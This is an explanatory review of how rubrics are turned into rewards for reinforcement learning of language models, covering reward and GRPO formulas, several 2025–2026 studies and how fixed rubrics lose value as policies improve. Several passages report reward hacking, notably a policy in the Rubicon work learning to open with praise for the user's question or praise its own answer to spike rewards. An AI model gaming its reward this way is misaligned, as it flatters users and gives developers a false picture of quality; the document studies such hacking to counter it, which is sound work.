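# Rubric-based rewards in reinforcement learning of language models, and what happens to fixed rubrics as the model improves

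## How a rubric becomes a reward in language-model training

A rubric is a written list of criteria for marking a piece of work, such as a student's essay. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the subject, traces the idea to educational measurement. In language-model training, one model writes an answer, another checks it against the rubric, and the checks add up to a score. That score is the reward, and reinforcement learning trains the first model to score higher. Developers usually write the rubric once, before training starts, but the model keeps changing. A rubric that distinguished good answers from bad ones early in training may later stop doing so, or may start to reward the wrong thing. In 2025 and 2026, several research groups studied when that happens and whether rewriting the rubric during training helps.

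### The training loop

In reinforcement learning, the language model being trained is called the policy. It can usually write fluent answers before this stage begins. For each prompt in a training set, the policy produces several answers, called rollouts, which differ because the model picks its words partly by chance. A judge, usually a separate language model, checks whether each rollout meets each criterion in the rubric. A formula combines these verdicts into one number, the reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the policy's parameters slightly to make high-reward rollouts more probable and low-reward ones less probable, and the updated policy produces new rollouts for the next round. When the verdicts come from a model rather than from people, researchers call the method reinforcement learning from AI feedback.

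In *Rubric-Grounded Reinforcement Learning*, Bhattarai, Boureima and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, on questions from a set of about 100,000 that a larger model had written from scientific and technical documents. Each question came with a source passage and a rubric of five to ten weighted criteria. The policy received only the question, while the judge also received the passage. At every step the policy wrote 32 rollouts for each of 64 prompts, so the judge had to mark 2,048 answers, and this marking took up most of the running time. The team therefore used a smaller model as the judge and a model six times its size to write the rubrics, which had to be done only once. Every rewrite would require running the rubric-writing model again, which is a reason to leave rubrics unchanged after training starts.

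### Tasks without an automatic check

In mathematics, a program can compare the policy's final number with the known answer, and in coding, it can run the policy's program against a set of tests. In *Rubric-Based Rewards for RL*, an overview of the field, Wolfe credits much of the recent progress in reasoning models to such rewards, because a fixed rule is harder to exploit than a learned score, so developers can train against it for longer.

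No such program exists for advice to a worried patient, a literature review or a short story. Many different answers can be good, so matching the policy's text against one reference answer punishes good answers that differ from it. An older solution is reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and its prediction serves as the reward. That works for almost any task, but it combines every aspect of quality into one preference, and the reward model can learn to favor length or formatting. A rubric instead has the judge answer a separate question about each aspect. Whether this helps depends on whether the judge can answer the questions and whether the rubric contains the right ones.

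### Early history, 2022 to 2024

An early precursor of rubric-based rewards was a set of 23 rules for Sparrow, a dialogue agent from DeepMind. Glaese, McAleese and colleagues (2022) describe it in *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements*, noting that many systems work where "there is no program that computes the system's objective". One rule, for example, banned financial advice. Human raters tried to lure Sparrow into breaking one rule at a time, then reported whether it had. A reward model learned to predict these reports, and the reward combined its mean score across the rules with a score for general preference. Sparrow broke the targeted rule in 8% of these conversations. The written rules stayed fixed, but the team kept collecting ratings on newer versions of the agent and retrained the reward models on them.

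Later the same year, *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues at Anthropic, 2022) replaced human raters with a language model for judging harmlessness, and called the method "RL from AI Feedback". The team wrote 16 principles, and for each pair of answers the language model chose the less harmful one according to a principle drawn at random. The team then trained a preference model on about 183,000 of these choices, together with human choices about helpfulness, and used it to supply the reward. Policies trained too long against the preference model became harsh, or padded their replies to hostile prompts with stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for". One remedy was to reword the principles to discourage overreaction, an early case of people revising criteria after seeing their effects in training. This seemed to help, though the team judged it only by reading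 samples.

Two further steps led to today's rubric rewards. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) trained a separate reward model for each kind of error. They scored irrelevance by part-sentence, false statements by sentence, and missing information for the whole answer. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI skipped training a preference model on the rules. They wrote yes-or-no propositions about an answer, for instance that it contains a short apology, had a grader model estimate the probability that each was true, and added the weighted sum to an existing helpfulness reward. In a human evaluation, their model avoided unsafe content in 97.3% of cases and wrongly refused 3% of harmless requests. A model trained on human safety labels avoided unsafe content every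 time but wrongly refused about 15%. The grader's mean accuracy on the propositions ranged from 44% for the smallest model to 94% for the largest. Mu and colleagues also warned that refusals are easy to itemise and that a high-quality essay would be much harder to reduce to rules. Much of the later work on rubrics addresses these harder tasks.

### From verdicts to a reward

Write $w_j$ for the weight of criterion $j$, and $v_j$ for the judge's verdict, 1 if the rollout meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. The reward in its common form is

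$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j v_j}{\sum_{j:\,w_j>0} w_j}.$$

Each criterion in the rubric has a weight, positive for a merit and negative for a fault, and a rollout "meets" a fault criterion by committing the fault. The reward is the sum of the weights of the criteria the rollout meets, divided by the sum of the positive weights only, so an answer with every merit and no fault scores exactly 1. If the merits add up to 10 points and a rollout earns them all but also commits a fault worth −4, its reward is 0.6. The reward is negative when a rollout's faults outweigh its merits.

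Details vary between systems. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, define the reward as a weighted sum and don't divide it by anything. Bhattarai and colleagues divide by the total weight, let the judge give partial credit on a criterion, and allow no negative weights. Chen and colleagues call a rubric "atomic" only if every criterion is a yes-or-no question.

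The weights also determine how much meeting one criterion makes up for missing others. With weights of 5, 3 and 2, a rollout that meets only the first criterion scores 0.5, and so does a rollout that meets only the other two. Both receive the same reward, even though the two answers may have nothing in common.

Splitting a judgement into parts gives some protection against a noisy judge. Bhattarai and colleagues show that if the judge's errors on different criteria are independent and equally large, the noise in the total shrinks as though the rubric had $(\sum_j w_j)^2 / \sum_j w_j^2$ equally weighted criteria. For weights of 5, 3 and 2, that is 100/38, or about 2.6. Errors that run in the same direction on every criterion, such as a bias toward long answers, do not average out.

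### From a reward to an update

A reward of 0.7 means little until there is something to compare it with. It may be excellent for a hard prompt and poor for an easy one. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the standard method in earlier work, trains a second network, often about as large as the policy, to predict what reward to expect. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), a paper on mathematical reasoning from the Chinese company DeepSeek, introduced a cheaper method, Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO. It samples a group of rollouts for the same prompt and measures each against the group. The advantage of rollout $i$ is

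$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar r}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the rollout's reward, $\bar r$ is the mean reward of the $G$ rollouts in the group, and $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of their rewards. A positive advantage makes the rollout's text more probable, a negative one less probable. Two brakes keep the policy from lurching: the method limits how much any one update can gain by shifting a token's probability, and it penalises drift away from a reference copy of the model. Because the advantage depends entirely on a rollout's siblings, GRPO usually runs with many more samples per prompt than earlier methods did, as the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains.

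In the basic version, every token in a rollout receives the same advantage, even if the judge deducted two points specifically for the third paragraph.

Take an invented rubric with three criteria worth 5, 3 and 2 points, and four rollouts for one prompt:

| Rollout | Criterion 1 (5 points) | Criterion 2 (3 points) | Criterion 3 (2 points) | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | met | met | met | 1.0 | 1.39 |
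| B | met | met | missed | 0.8 | 0.28 |
| C | met | missed | missed | 0.5 | −1.39 |
| D | met | missed | met | 0.7 | −0.28 |

The mean reward is 0.75. The four deviations from it are 0.25, 0.05, −0.25 and −0.05, and their standard deviation (dividing by four, not three) is about 0.18. Dividing each deviation by this standard deviation gives the last column. The update therefore pushes the policy strongly towards A, slightly towards B, strongly away from C and slightly away from D.

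All four rollouts meet the first criterion, which is worth half the points, so it doesn't affect the advantages. It adds 0.5 to every reward and to the mean, and subtracting the mean cancels it. If the criterion is removed from the rubric, the rewards become 1.0, 0.6, 0 and 0.4, and the advantages stay the same. Raising its weight to 500 would not change them either, although in a variant of GRPO that skips the division by the standard deviation, the extra weight would shrink the update. A criterion that every current rollout meets is called saturated. One that no current rollout meets is called out of reach, and it also has no effect on the advantages. The first criterion may still be the most important thing about the answer, but for this prompt at this point in training, the training signal comes entirely from the other two.

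Correct verdicts on a saturated criterion don't affect the advantages, but a single wrong verdict can still change a rollout's reward by the criterion's full weight. Suppose the judge misreads rollout A and marks the first criterion as missed. A's reward falls to 0.5 and its advantage falls from 1.39 to −0.96, so the update pushes the policy away from the best of the four answers.

If all four rollouts earn the same reward, every deviation is zero and so is every advantage. Strictly, the formula gives zero divided by zero, so implementations have to handle this case separately. Bhattarai and colleagues set the advantage to 0 whenever the standard deviation is 0. (They also compare each rollout with the mean of the others, which multiplies every deviation by $G/(G-1)$, an increase of about 3% for their groups of 32.) The policy then learns nothing from this prompt about what the rubric rewards,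 even though the judge has marked every answer in full. The answers may all be perfect or all hopeless, or they may meet different criteria but reach the same total, so that the differences between their verdicts are lost in the sum.

### One rubric for all prompts, or one for each

A dataset-level rubric, such as Sparrow's rules or Anthropic's principles, applies one list of criteria to every prompt in a task or dataset. The list is short enough for people to read and debate, but it has to stay general, so it can require accuracy but not include the facts that an accurate answer to a particular question must contain. An instance-specific rubric is written for a single prompt and can include those facts. *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), which helped establish this second form, has a language model write each rubric with a reference answer in view and sort its items into essential, important,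 optional and "pitfall" criteria. Shan and Shao describe a general constitution as a prior distribution over criteria, and a rubric for one prompt as the result of conditioning that distribution on the prompt. Most systems train on a single such rubric, and Shan and Shao regard exploitation of a rubric as overfitting to that one estimate.

The best-known instance-specific rubrics written by people come from HealthBench (2025), a benchmark of medical conversations. Physicians wrote a separate rubric for each conversation, with self-contained criteria that reward or penalise an answer, each weighted by importance. A language model then marks each criterion as pass or fail, as Wolfe describes. Many training experiments from 2025 and 2026 use these rubrics, some as the reward and others as the final test. A test needs criteria that rank finished models correctly, whereas a reward needs criteria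 that some of a model's answers meet and others don't, even as the model improves.

### Static, monotonic and adaptive schemes

A rubric is static if its criteria and weights stay the same throughout training, no matter how much work went into making it demanding beforehand. A monotonic scheme only adds or tightens criteria. An adaptive rubric changes its criteria or weights in response to the policy's current answers.

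The first criterion in the example is saturated, so a static rubric would keep giving every rollout 5 points for it. A monotonic scheme might replace it with a stricter version that only some rollouts meet. An adaptive rubric could do the same or move weight to the second and third criteria, and it could return to an easier version if no rollout met the stricter one. A scheme can be both monotonic and adaptive, because "monotonic" describes the direction of change and "adaptive" describes its cause. For instance, a scheme that adds criteria based on the policy's latest answers and never drops old ones is both.

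The idea of updating the source of reward as the policy changes predates adaptive rubrics. *DeepSeekMath* notes that as training proceeds, an old learned reward model may no longer be enough to supervise the current policy, so it retrains the reward model on the policy's newer outputs, with 10% of older data mixed in. A fixed rubric has the same problem and is also open to reward hacking, in which the policy's measured reward rises while the quality of its outputs declines. But Shan and Shao warn that changing the rubric along with the policy can create feedback loops, let the criteria drift, and make the result depend on the quirks of one judge. A changing rubric also makes the reward curve harder to interpret, because a score of 0.7 late in training is not based on the same criteria as a score of 0.7 at the start. Only a separate, unchanging test can then show whether the policy has improved.

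## Fixed criteria written for each prompt (Rubrics as Rewards)

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Anisha Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI gave every training prompt its own rubric and left it unchanged throughout training. They tested whether a policy learns more from the rubrics than from a judge's overall rating. Later experiments often use their method as a baseline.

### Drafting the rubric

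The team took about 20,000 medical prompts and about 20,000 science prompts from existing question sets, along with their reference answers. Two OpenAI models wrote the rubrics, GPT-4o for medicine and o3-mini for science. The rubric-writing model receives a question and its reference answer, and must produce 7 to 20 criteria that a judge can apply without looking anything up. Each criterion gets a numeric weight and one of four categories:

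- Essential: a fact or safety check without which the answer counts as invalid.
- Important: reasoning or completeness that strongly affects quality.
- Optional: style or extra depth.
- Pitfall: a mistake or omission that is common on this particular question.

Most rubrics came out near the minimum length, at 7.5 criteria on average.

The reference answer stands in for an expert. The model that writes the rubric can copy a specific dose or diagnosis from it into a criterion, so the judge doesn't need medical knowledge. Errors in the reference can get into the rubric the same way.

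One published sample is a question about how much sodium bicarbonate a 65 kg man with dangerously acidic blood should get in the first four hours. The reference answer calculates a full correction of 780 mEq (milliequivalents, a unit of dose) but recommends only about 150 mEq, because correcting too fast is risky. The table paraphrases the rubric and applies it to two invented answers. Answer A calculates 780 mEq from the patient's data and recommends giving all of it. Answer B recommends about 150 mEq and explains the danger of overcorrection, but shows no calculation.

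| Criterion | Category | Drafted weight | Weight in training | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the bicarbonate formula | Essential | 5 | 1.0 | met | missed |
| Recommends about 150 mEq over four hours | Essential | 5 | 1.0 | missed | met |
| Explains why the first correction is only partial | Important | 4 | 0.7 | missed | met |
| Shows the calculation, then the reduced dose | Important | 3 | 0.7 | missed | missed |
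| Uses the patient's weight and blood values correctly | Important | 3 | 0.7 | met | missed |
| Interprets the base deficit as a reason for caution | Optional | 2 | 0.3 | missed | missed |
| Mentions the risk of overcorrection | Pitfall | −1 | 0.9 | missed | met |

The drafted pitfall describes the fault (leaving out the warning), so its weight is negative. For training, the team phrased pitfalls positively and gave them positive weights, as in the table. The published samples are inconsistent, though. In the science sample, one pitfall is worded as avoiding a wrong assumption but still has a weight of −1, which, read literally, would penalise a correct answer. Anyone reusing the released rubrics should check the sign of each weight.

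### Separate verdicts or one overall score

The team tried two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In explicit aggregation, the judge decides on each criterion separately, and the reward is the usual weighted sum divided by the total weight. The team set the weights by hand from the categories, as in the fourth column. The weights for this rubric add up to 5.3, so answer A scores 1.7/5.3, or 0.32, and answer B scores 2.6/5.3, or 0.49. Answer A recommends more than five times the reference dose and still gets about a third of the points. Under the writing instructions, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but in the weighted sum it loses only 19% of the total points for that miss.

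In implicit aggregation, the judge reads the whole rubric, including the category labels, and gives the answer a single rating from 1 to 10. Nobody has to choose weights, and the judge can treat a dangerous dose as disqualifying. This method also takes one judgement per rollout instead of seven or eight. But the rating doesn't record which criteria the answer met, so a developer can't see when a criterion is saturated. Any method that reweights or replaces individual criteria has to get separate verdicts another way.

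### How much the rubrics helped

The team trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, with GRPO for 300 steps, using 16 rollouts per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge. For comparison, they trained two other copies without a rubric. For one, the judge rated each answer from 1 to 10 on a Likert scale. For the other, the judge also saw the reference answer. They trained a third copy using the same four generic criteria for every prompt, such as correctness and conciseness.

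The team tested the medical policies on HealthBench and the science policies on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level multiple-choice questions. Implicit aggregation did best overall. Its relative gains over the plain Likert rating were up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, and it slightly outperformed the rating that used a reference answer. Generic criteria did worse than criteria written for each prompt.

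The second version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, from 3 October 2025, reports a 31% gain on HealthBench, and the ICLR 2026 conference version keeps that figure. Some accounts give 28%, which comes from the first version, from 23 July 2025, and refers to HealthBench-1k, a subset of 1,000 prompts. Scale's page for the paper still shows the older abstract.

A smaller experiment helps separate the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. The team trained policies on 3,500 HealthBench prompts, for which physicians had already written rubrics, and tested them on HealthBench-1k.

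| Source of the reward | Score on HealthBench-1k |
|---|---|
| Likert rating, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Likert rating with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physicians' rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, with a reference answer | 35.9% |

Adding a reference answer to the plain rating raised the score by 7.8 points. Adding a rubric instead raised it by 8.1 points if the rubric was written without a reference answer, and by 12 if it was written with one. So the rubric and the reference answer each help, and their benefits partly overlap. The weakest rubric method beat the rating with a reference answer by only 0.3 points, though the paper describes it as significantly better. Elsewhere, the paper reports 37.2% for what appears to be the same recipe as the last row, so differences of about a point, including the one between physicians'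 and model-written rubrics, probably don't mean much.

Changing the details of the rubric had a modest effect on the score. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it from 37.2% to 34.9%, removing the pitfalls made no difference, and removing the category labels raised it to 38.8%. The team suspects that the pitfalls were weak because writing a good one requires predicting how the policy will fail. The size of the model that wrote the rubrics also had a modest effect. Without reference answers, rubrics by GPT-4o led to a score of 34.2%, and rubrics by a Qwen model no larger than the policy led to 31.9%.

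A rubric can also make up for a weak judge. With a 7-billion-parameter judge, training with a rubric reached 26.7%, compared with 22.0% for plain rating. With a 14-billion-parameter judge, the difference was only 0.1 points.

GPT-4o-mini supplied the reward during training and also graded the HealthBench answers, so a policy that had learned to exploit this judge would have scored well on the test too. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because its questions have fixed correct answers, and the gain there was much smaller. I read the results as fairly good evidence that a fixed rubric can beat a single overall rating over 300 steps.

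Rubrics as Rewards compares finished policies and never tries a revised rubric, so its results cannot show how long the rubrics would have stayed useful. The paper suggests, as future work, changing the criteria's weights during training so that correctness counts most at first and style or safety later.

### Checklists drawn from real mistakes

If writing good pitfall criteria depends on knowing how a model fails, one option is to collect failures first. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) did this for 130,000 instructions from WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations. Four Qwen models of different sizes gave answers of varying quality to each instruction. A 72-billion-parameter Qwen model then listed the ways an answer could fail and wrote a checklist of yes-or-no questions, each with an importance weight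 from 0 to 100.

The same large model scored each answer on each checklist question from 0 to 100, and the team averaged 25 scores to reduce noise. When a program could check a requirement, such as whether a certain word appears, they included its result in the average. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, wrote two answers per instruction. The team kept the 40% of pairs that differed most on at least one checklist question and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred.

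They then trained the policy with direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred answers more probable and the rejected ones less so. Unlike GRPO, this setup uses a fixed set of answers collected before training. The checklists never graded answers from an improved policy, so the experiment tests whether they are good at comparing answers, but not whether they become less useful as the policy improves.

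The most informative comparison used the same judge and the same 25 scores, but no checklist. On three tests of instruction-following, that made the policy slightly worse than before training, whereas checklists made it better:

| Test | Before training | Judge without checklist | Judge with checklist |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFEval (average) | 77.3 | 75.2 | 78.6 |
| InFoBench (overall) | 78.1 | 76.1 | 84.1 |
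| FollowBench (all constraints met) | 71.4 | 70.3 | 75.3 |

One of the paper's examples suggests why. Asked to translate a greeting into Spanish, the policy produced one correct translation and one answer containing fragments of several languages. The judge gave both 100 points when it had no checklist, but with a checklist it gave the correct translation 95 and the other answer 0.

Basing the checklists on real mistakes also helped on FollowBench, where it led to 75.3%, against 72.8% for checklists written from the instruction alone. The two kinds were about equal on InFoBench.

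The paper's results don't fully support its title. Skywork, a reward model trained on preferences, produced a much better policy on AlpacaEval, a test of general conversation (44.8 against 36.2), though it lowered the scores on IFEval and FollowBench. Checklists also require a lot of computation. Scoring the answers took 92 hours on a machine with eight high-end graphics processors. Using five scores per question instead of 25 cut this to 40 hours but made the FollowBench gains less consistent.

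In early trials, the policy sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, so Viswanathan and colleagues added an item to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly and in a suitable tone.

### A large bank of rubrics, revised after reward hacking

Huang, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), at Ant Group and Zhejiang University, encountered reward hacking on a larger scale in *Reinforcement Learning with Rubric Anchors*. They built a bank of over 10,000 rubrics, written by people, language models or both, and used it to train Qwen3-30B-A3B on roughly 5,000 samples. They named the system Rubicon. Simply adding more rubrics brought only marginal gains, and relying on a single rubric made the reward easier to exploit.

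Rubicon's rubrics range from programs that check strict constraints to broad criteria for creative writing, which the judge scores on a scale. In addition to a weighted sum, Rubicon uses one rule that gives diminishing returns for excelling on a single criterion and another that cancels the whole reward if an answer fails a critical criterion. In the bicarbonate example, such a veto could have reduced answer A's score from 0.32 to 0.

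Training on rubrics for one kind of task made the model worse at another. Training only on creativity and empathy lowered the score on Collie, a test of strict constraints, by 6.0 points, while training only on instruction-following lowered the score on EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, by 2.2. The team called this the "seesaw effect" and split training into two stages, first instruction-following and then open-ended tasks. Before and between stages, they also removed prompts on which the base model scored very high or very low.

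During the early runs, the policy learned to exploit particular criteria. The team examined answers with suspiciously high rewards and wrote a new rubric to penalize the patterns they found. It gives zero to any answer that opens with praise for the user's question or contains praise for the answer itself. According to Huang and colleagues, this stopped the sudden reward spikes that had made further training useless, and allowed longer runs. The original rubrics therefore became inadequate within a single project, though the paper doesn't say after how many steps.

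The finished model averaged 70.5 on seven benchmarks, mostly of writing, emotional intelligence and instruction-following, up from 65.3 before this training. It kept its general abilities on average, though its score on the AIME 2024 mathematics test rose by 4.2 points and its score on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, fell by 4.3. The paper does not compare the model with a policy trained on a single overall rating, so it offers less evidence than the other two on whether the rubrics themselves caused the improvement.

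It also includes a sample that shows how loosely a judge can apply a broad criterion. The rubric asks for a plain narrative style, with short sentences and restrained emotion. Asked when it had felt most alive, the trained model invented a solo trek through the Swiss Alps and described its body as "a symphony of ache".

### Rubrics in the training of Kimi K2

The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025), from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes two uses of rubrics in training a large released model. The first was to filter training data. Moonshot generated simulated tasks that required the model to use software tools, and gave each task a rubric defining success. A judge checked every attempt against the rubric, and Moonshot used only the successful ones for supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate examples.

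The second use is as a reward, for tasks such as creative writing that have no automatic check. K2 acts as its own judge, comparing its answers in pairs and ranking them. It applies core rubrics that express Moonshot's general values, prescriptive rubrics meant to prevent reward hacking, and rubrics that Moonshot's data team wrote for particular kinds of instruction. According to a tutorial by the cloud company DigitalOcean, the core rubrics cover clarity, conversational fluency and objectivity, and the prescriptive ones forbid opening praise and self-justification. Rubicon's extra rubric penalises nearly the same habits.

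Some rubrics can be mandatory, but K2 may weigh the others against its own learned preferences. This resembles implicit aggregation, except that it produces a ranking instead of a rating.

K2 combines these rewards with automatic checks for mathematics and code. Chen and colleagues cite an experiment in which a similar mixture did better than either kind of reward alone. Moonshot also uses the checkable tasks to keep training the judge while the policy improves, so how the judge applies a rubric can change even if the wording stays the same. Moonshot expects that training the judge on problems with known answers will also make it better at judging creative writing, but its description of the method includes no experiment testing this.

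## Making rubrics harder in advance (Chasing the Tail and RubricHub)

A fixed rubric gives less guidance as more of the policy's answers meet its criteria. One remedy is to make the rubric demanding enough before training that even strong answers miss some criteria. Another is to start with an easy rubric and add criteria on a set schedule. Both have raised test scores, but the policy may be unable to meet the harder criteria, and a plan fixed in advance can't be adjusted when that happens.

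### Why mistakes about the best answers cost the most

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, start from the usual goal of this kind of training: raise the expected reward while penalising drift from the starting policy. Write $\pi_0(y\mid x)$ for the probability that the starting policy gives answer $y$ to prompt $x$, $r(x,y)$ for the reward, and $\beta$ for the strength of the penalty. The policy that best meets the goal is

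$$\pi_r(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

Each answer's new probability is proportional to its starting probability times $\exp(r/\beta)$, where $r$ is the answer's score. With $\beta = 0.1$, if one answer scores 0.1 more than another, the ratio of its probability to the other's grows by a factor of about 2.7. If it scores 0.5 more, the ratio grows by a factor of about 148. A smaller $\beta$ weakens the penalty, so training can move the model further from its starting probabilities.

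If the reward for each of the starting policy's answers equals its rank by true quality, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best, then at $\beta = 0.1$ the trained policy draws 63% of its answers from the best tenth and less than 1% from the worse half. How a rubric orders the worse half therefore hardly matters, but a mistake about the best tenth affects most of what the trained policy writes.

Zhang and colleagues turn this into a theorem. Let $q(s)$ be the true quality of an answer to which the rubric gives the score $s$. The win rate, meaning the chance that the trained policy's answer beats a random answer from the starting policy, is an average of $q(s)$ in which each score counts in proportion to $e^{s/\beta}$:

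$$\text{win rate} = \int_0^1 q(s)\, e^{s/\beta}\,ds \;\Big/ \int_0^1 e^{s/\beta}\,ds.$$

The exponential gives the highest scores the most influence. Working through the formula for three values of $\beta$ gives these win rates:

| How the rubric ranks answers | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.04$ | $\beta = 0.01$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| All correctly | 90.0% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
| Worst tenth in reverse order | 90.0% | 96.0% | 99.0% |
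| Best tenth in reverse order | 89.0% | 92.5% | 91.0% |

In the last row, the win rate rises and then falls as training optimizes the reward more strongly. Researchers call this form of reward hacking over-optimization. At first the mistake lowers the win rate by only one point, so a short training run might not reveal it. Zhang and colleagues also analyzed the opposite case, a reward that ranks only the best 10% correctly and misgrades the rest. With this reward, the win rate quickly approaches the optimum once the policy has moved a moderate distance from its starting point.

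The theorem leaves out two common problems. It assumes that the score depends only on true quality, so two equally good answers always score the same. A judge that favors long answers breaks that assumption. The theorem also assumes that the rubric never gives a tie, but Zhang and colleagues point out that an excellent answer and a merely great one can easily tie. Training then can't favor the better one.

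### Comparing pairs of strong answers

A policy rarely produces excellent answers at the start of training, so Zhang and colleagues took them from stronger models. An ordinary reward model trained on such answers may learn their style instead of their quality. In the team's test, adding 5,000 of them to a reward model's training data did not help it guide the policy. A rubric should be less vulnerable to this problem because the judge checks only the listed criteria.

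GPT-4.1 first drafts a rubric from the prompt alone, with yes-or-no criteria weighted from 1 to 3. The drafting instructions suggest that a model should fail about half of them. The team then repeats two steps:

1. Score a pool of answers with the current rubric and pick the two highest.
2. Have GPT-4.1 work out how the two differ and turn the differences into new or sharper criteria.

For one medical prompt, two strong answers tied under the first draft of the rubric. The new criterion required the answer to mention that urgent imaging is needed to confirm the diagnosis, and only one of the two did.

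The team trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO. They compared "good" answers from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite with "great" ones from the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and also tried a varied pool of 16 answers from several strong models. The table's win rates are against Qwen3-8B, Alibaba's finished version of the same model, with GPT-4.1 as the judge. The last two columns show how often the rubric gave a higher score to the answer GPT-4.1 preferred, counting ties as errors.

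| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench score | Finance win rate | Agreement, strong pairs | Agreement, weak pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt only | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 40.3% | 66.2% |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 42.2% | 67.9% |
| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 45.8% | 66.7% |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 49.2% | 68.9% |
| Four great, varied pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 47.9% | 69.8% |

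One great pair helped more than one good pair, as the theory predicts. The larger gains came with four great pairs, but the team didn't try four good pairs, so part of that improvement may come from revising the rubric more often. The final row fits the theory less neatly, since varied answers produced the best policy even though agreement on strong pairs fell slightly. The first draft of the rubric, written from the prompt alone, was a weak reward. The policy trained on it had a lower health win rate than the 25.8% achieved by imitating Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers.

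To test over-optimization, the team trained for much longer on health and finance. With the first-draft rubrics, or rubrics refined on a single pair, win rates and benchmark scores peaked early and then dropped quickly. The harder rubrics, refined on several varied pairs, delayed the decline until late in training. The team deliberately used GPT-4.1 both to write the rubrics and to choose the winners, so that different preferences between writer and judge couldn't distort the comparison. The benchmarks are a useful check because their criteria came from human experts.

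### RubricHub's three stages

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *RubricHub*, applied a similar idea to about 110,000 prompts in medicine, science, instruction-following, writing and chat. They built each rubric in three stages:

1. Drafting. A model reads the prompt, a sample answer and a list of principles, for instance that each criterion should test one thing and that a judge should be able to verify it. The sample answer keeps the criteria from becoming generic.
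2. Merging. Several models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, draft rubrics for the same prompt. A model then combines them, removing duplicates and settling conflicts, so that the result depends less on one model's blind spots.
3. Difficulty evolution. A model studies two of the highest-scoring answers, looks for qualities that the merged rubric misses, and adds criteria for them. Where the merged rubric checks that code is correct, for example, an added criterion might check that it handles an edge case efficiently.

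Medical and writing prompts averaged more than 30 criteria each. Even Qwen3-235B, which is far larger than the models the team trained, scored only about 0.6 on the finished rubrics, leaving plenty of room for improvement.

To measure each stage, the team trained Qwen3-14B-Base on the medical rubrics as they stood after it:

| Rubrics used for training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| One model, no drafting aids | 60.9 | 71.7 |
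| With sample answers and principles | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| With merging | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| With difficulty evolution | 66.2 | 79.5 |

On HealthBench, more than half of the total gain came from better drafting, and difficulty evolution added 1.2 points. Its effect on LLMEval-Med, another medical test, is uncertain because the paper reports two scores for what appears to be the same final policy, 79.5 in the tables and 75.3 in the text. If the lower figure is correct, the harder criteria did not improve the score on that test.

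Li and colleagues also generated new rubrics for the questions in *Rubrics as Rewards*. Training on these instead of the originals raised the HealthBench score from 47.7 to 62.1, though some of the gain may come from using much newer models to write the rubrics. Adding negative criteria for mistakes lowered the score from 66.2 to 63.2, which the team attributes to judges being bad at checking those criteria.

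The team first trained its best medical policy to imitate high-scoring GPT-5.1 answers and then trained it on the rubrics. The policy scored 69.3 on HealthBench, above the 67.2 reported for GPT-5. Scores rose quickly during training and then levelled off. The team did not test whether the harder criteria delayed that plateau, so the experiment supports the claim that harder rubrics give a better reward, but it does not show that they stay useful for longer.

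### A new criterion every 100 steps

The rubrics in both projects stay fixed once training starts. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) tests a monotonic schedule, which only adds criteria. Its main policy, Qwen3-4B, learns to write short stories. Training starts with one criterion, that the story should follow the prompt. The schedule adds another every 100 steps, moving from plot and character to style and originality, until there are 13.

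The newest criterion gets half of the total weight, and the earlier ones share the other half equally. With $k$ criteria, each earlier one has a weight of $1/(2(k-1))$, which is 0.125 when there are five. By the end, each earlier criterion has a weight of about 0.04, so it remains in the rubric but has little influence.

The scheme also replaces yes-or-no verdicts with pairwise comparisons. A frozen copy of the starting policy compares every pair among eight rollouts on each criterion, and a rollout's reward is its weighted share of wins. If eight stories all had coherent plots, yes-or-no verdicts would give them the same mark for plot. Pairwise comparisons still separate them because one story in each pair has to win, but this only helps if the judge can detect a real difference.

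To choose the interval, the team trained separate policies, each on a single criterion. The policies kept improving on their criteria, but overall story quality peaked at around step 100 and then declined. This is direct evidence that training on a fixed criterion can start to reduce quality while the policy is still getting better at meeting it.

The table separates the effect of the growing rubric from that of pairwise comparison. FictionBench tests story writing, and its results are win rates against the untrained policy. The HealthBench columns show improvement over the untrained policy, and the consensus subset contains only criteria that several medical professionals validated.

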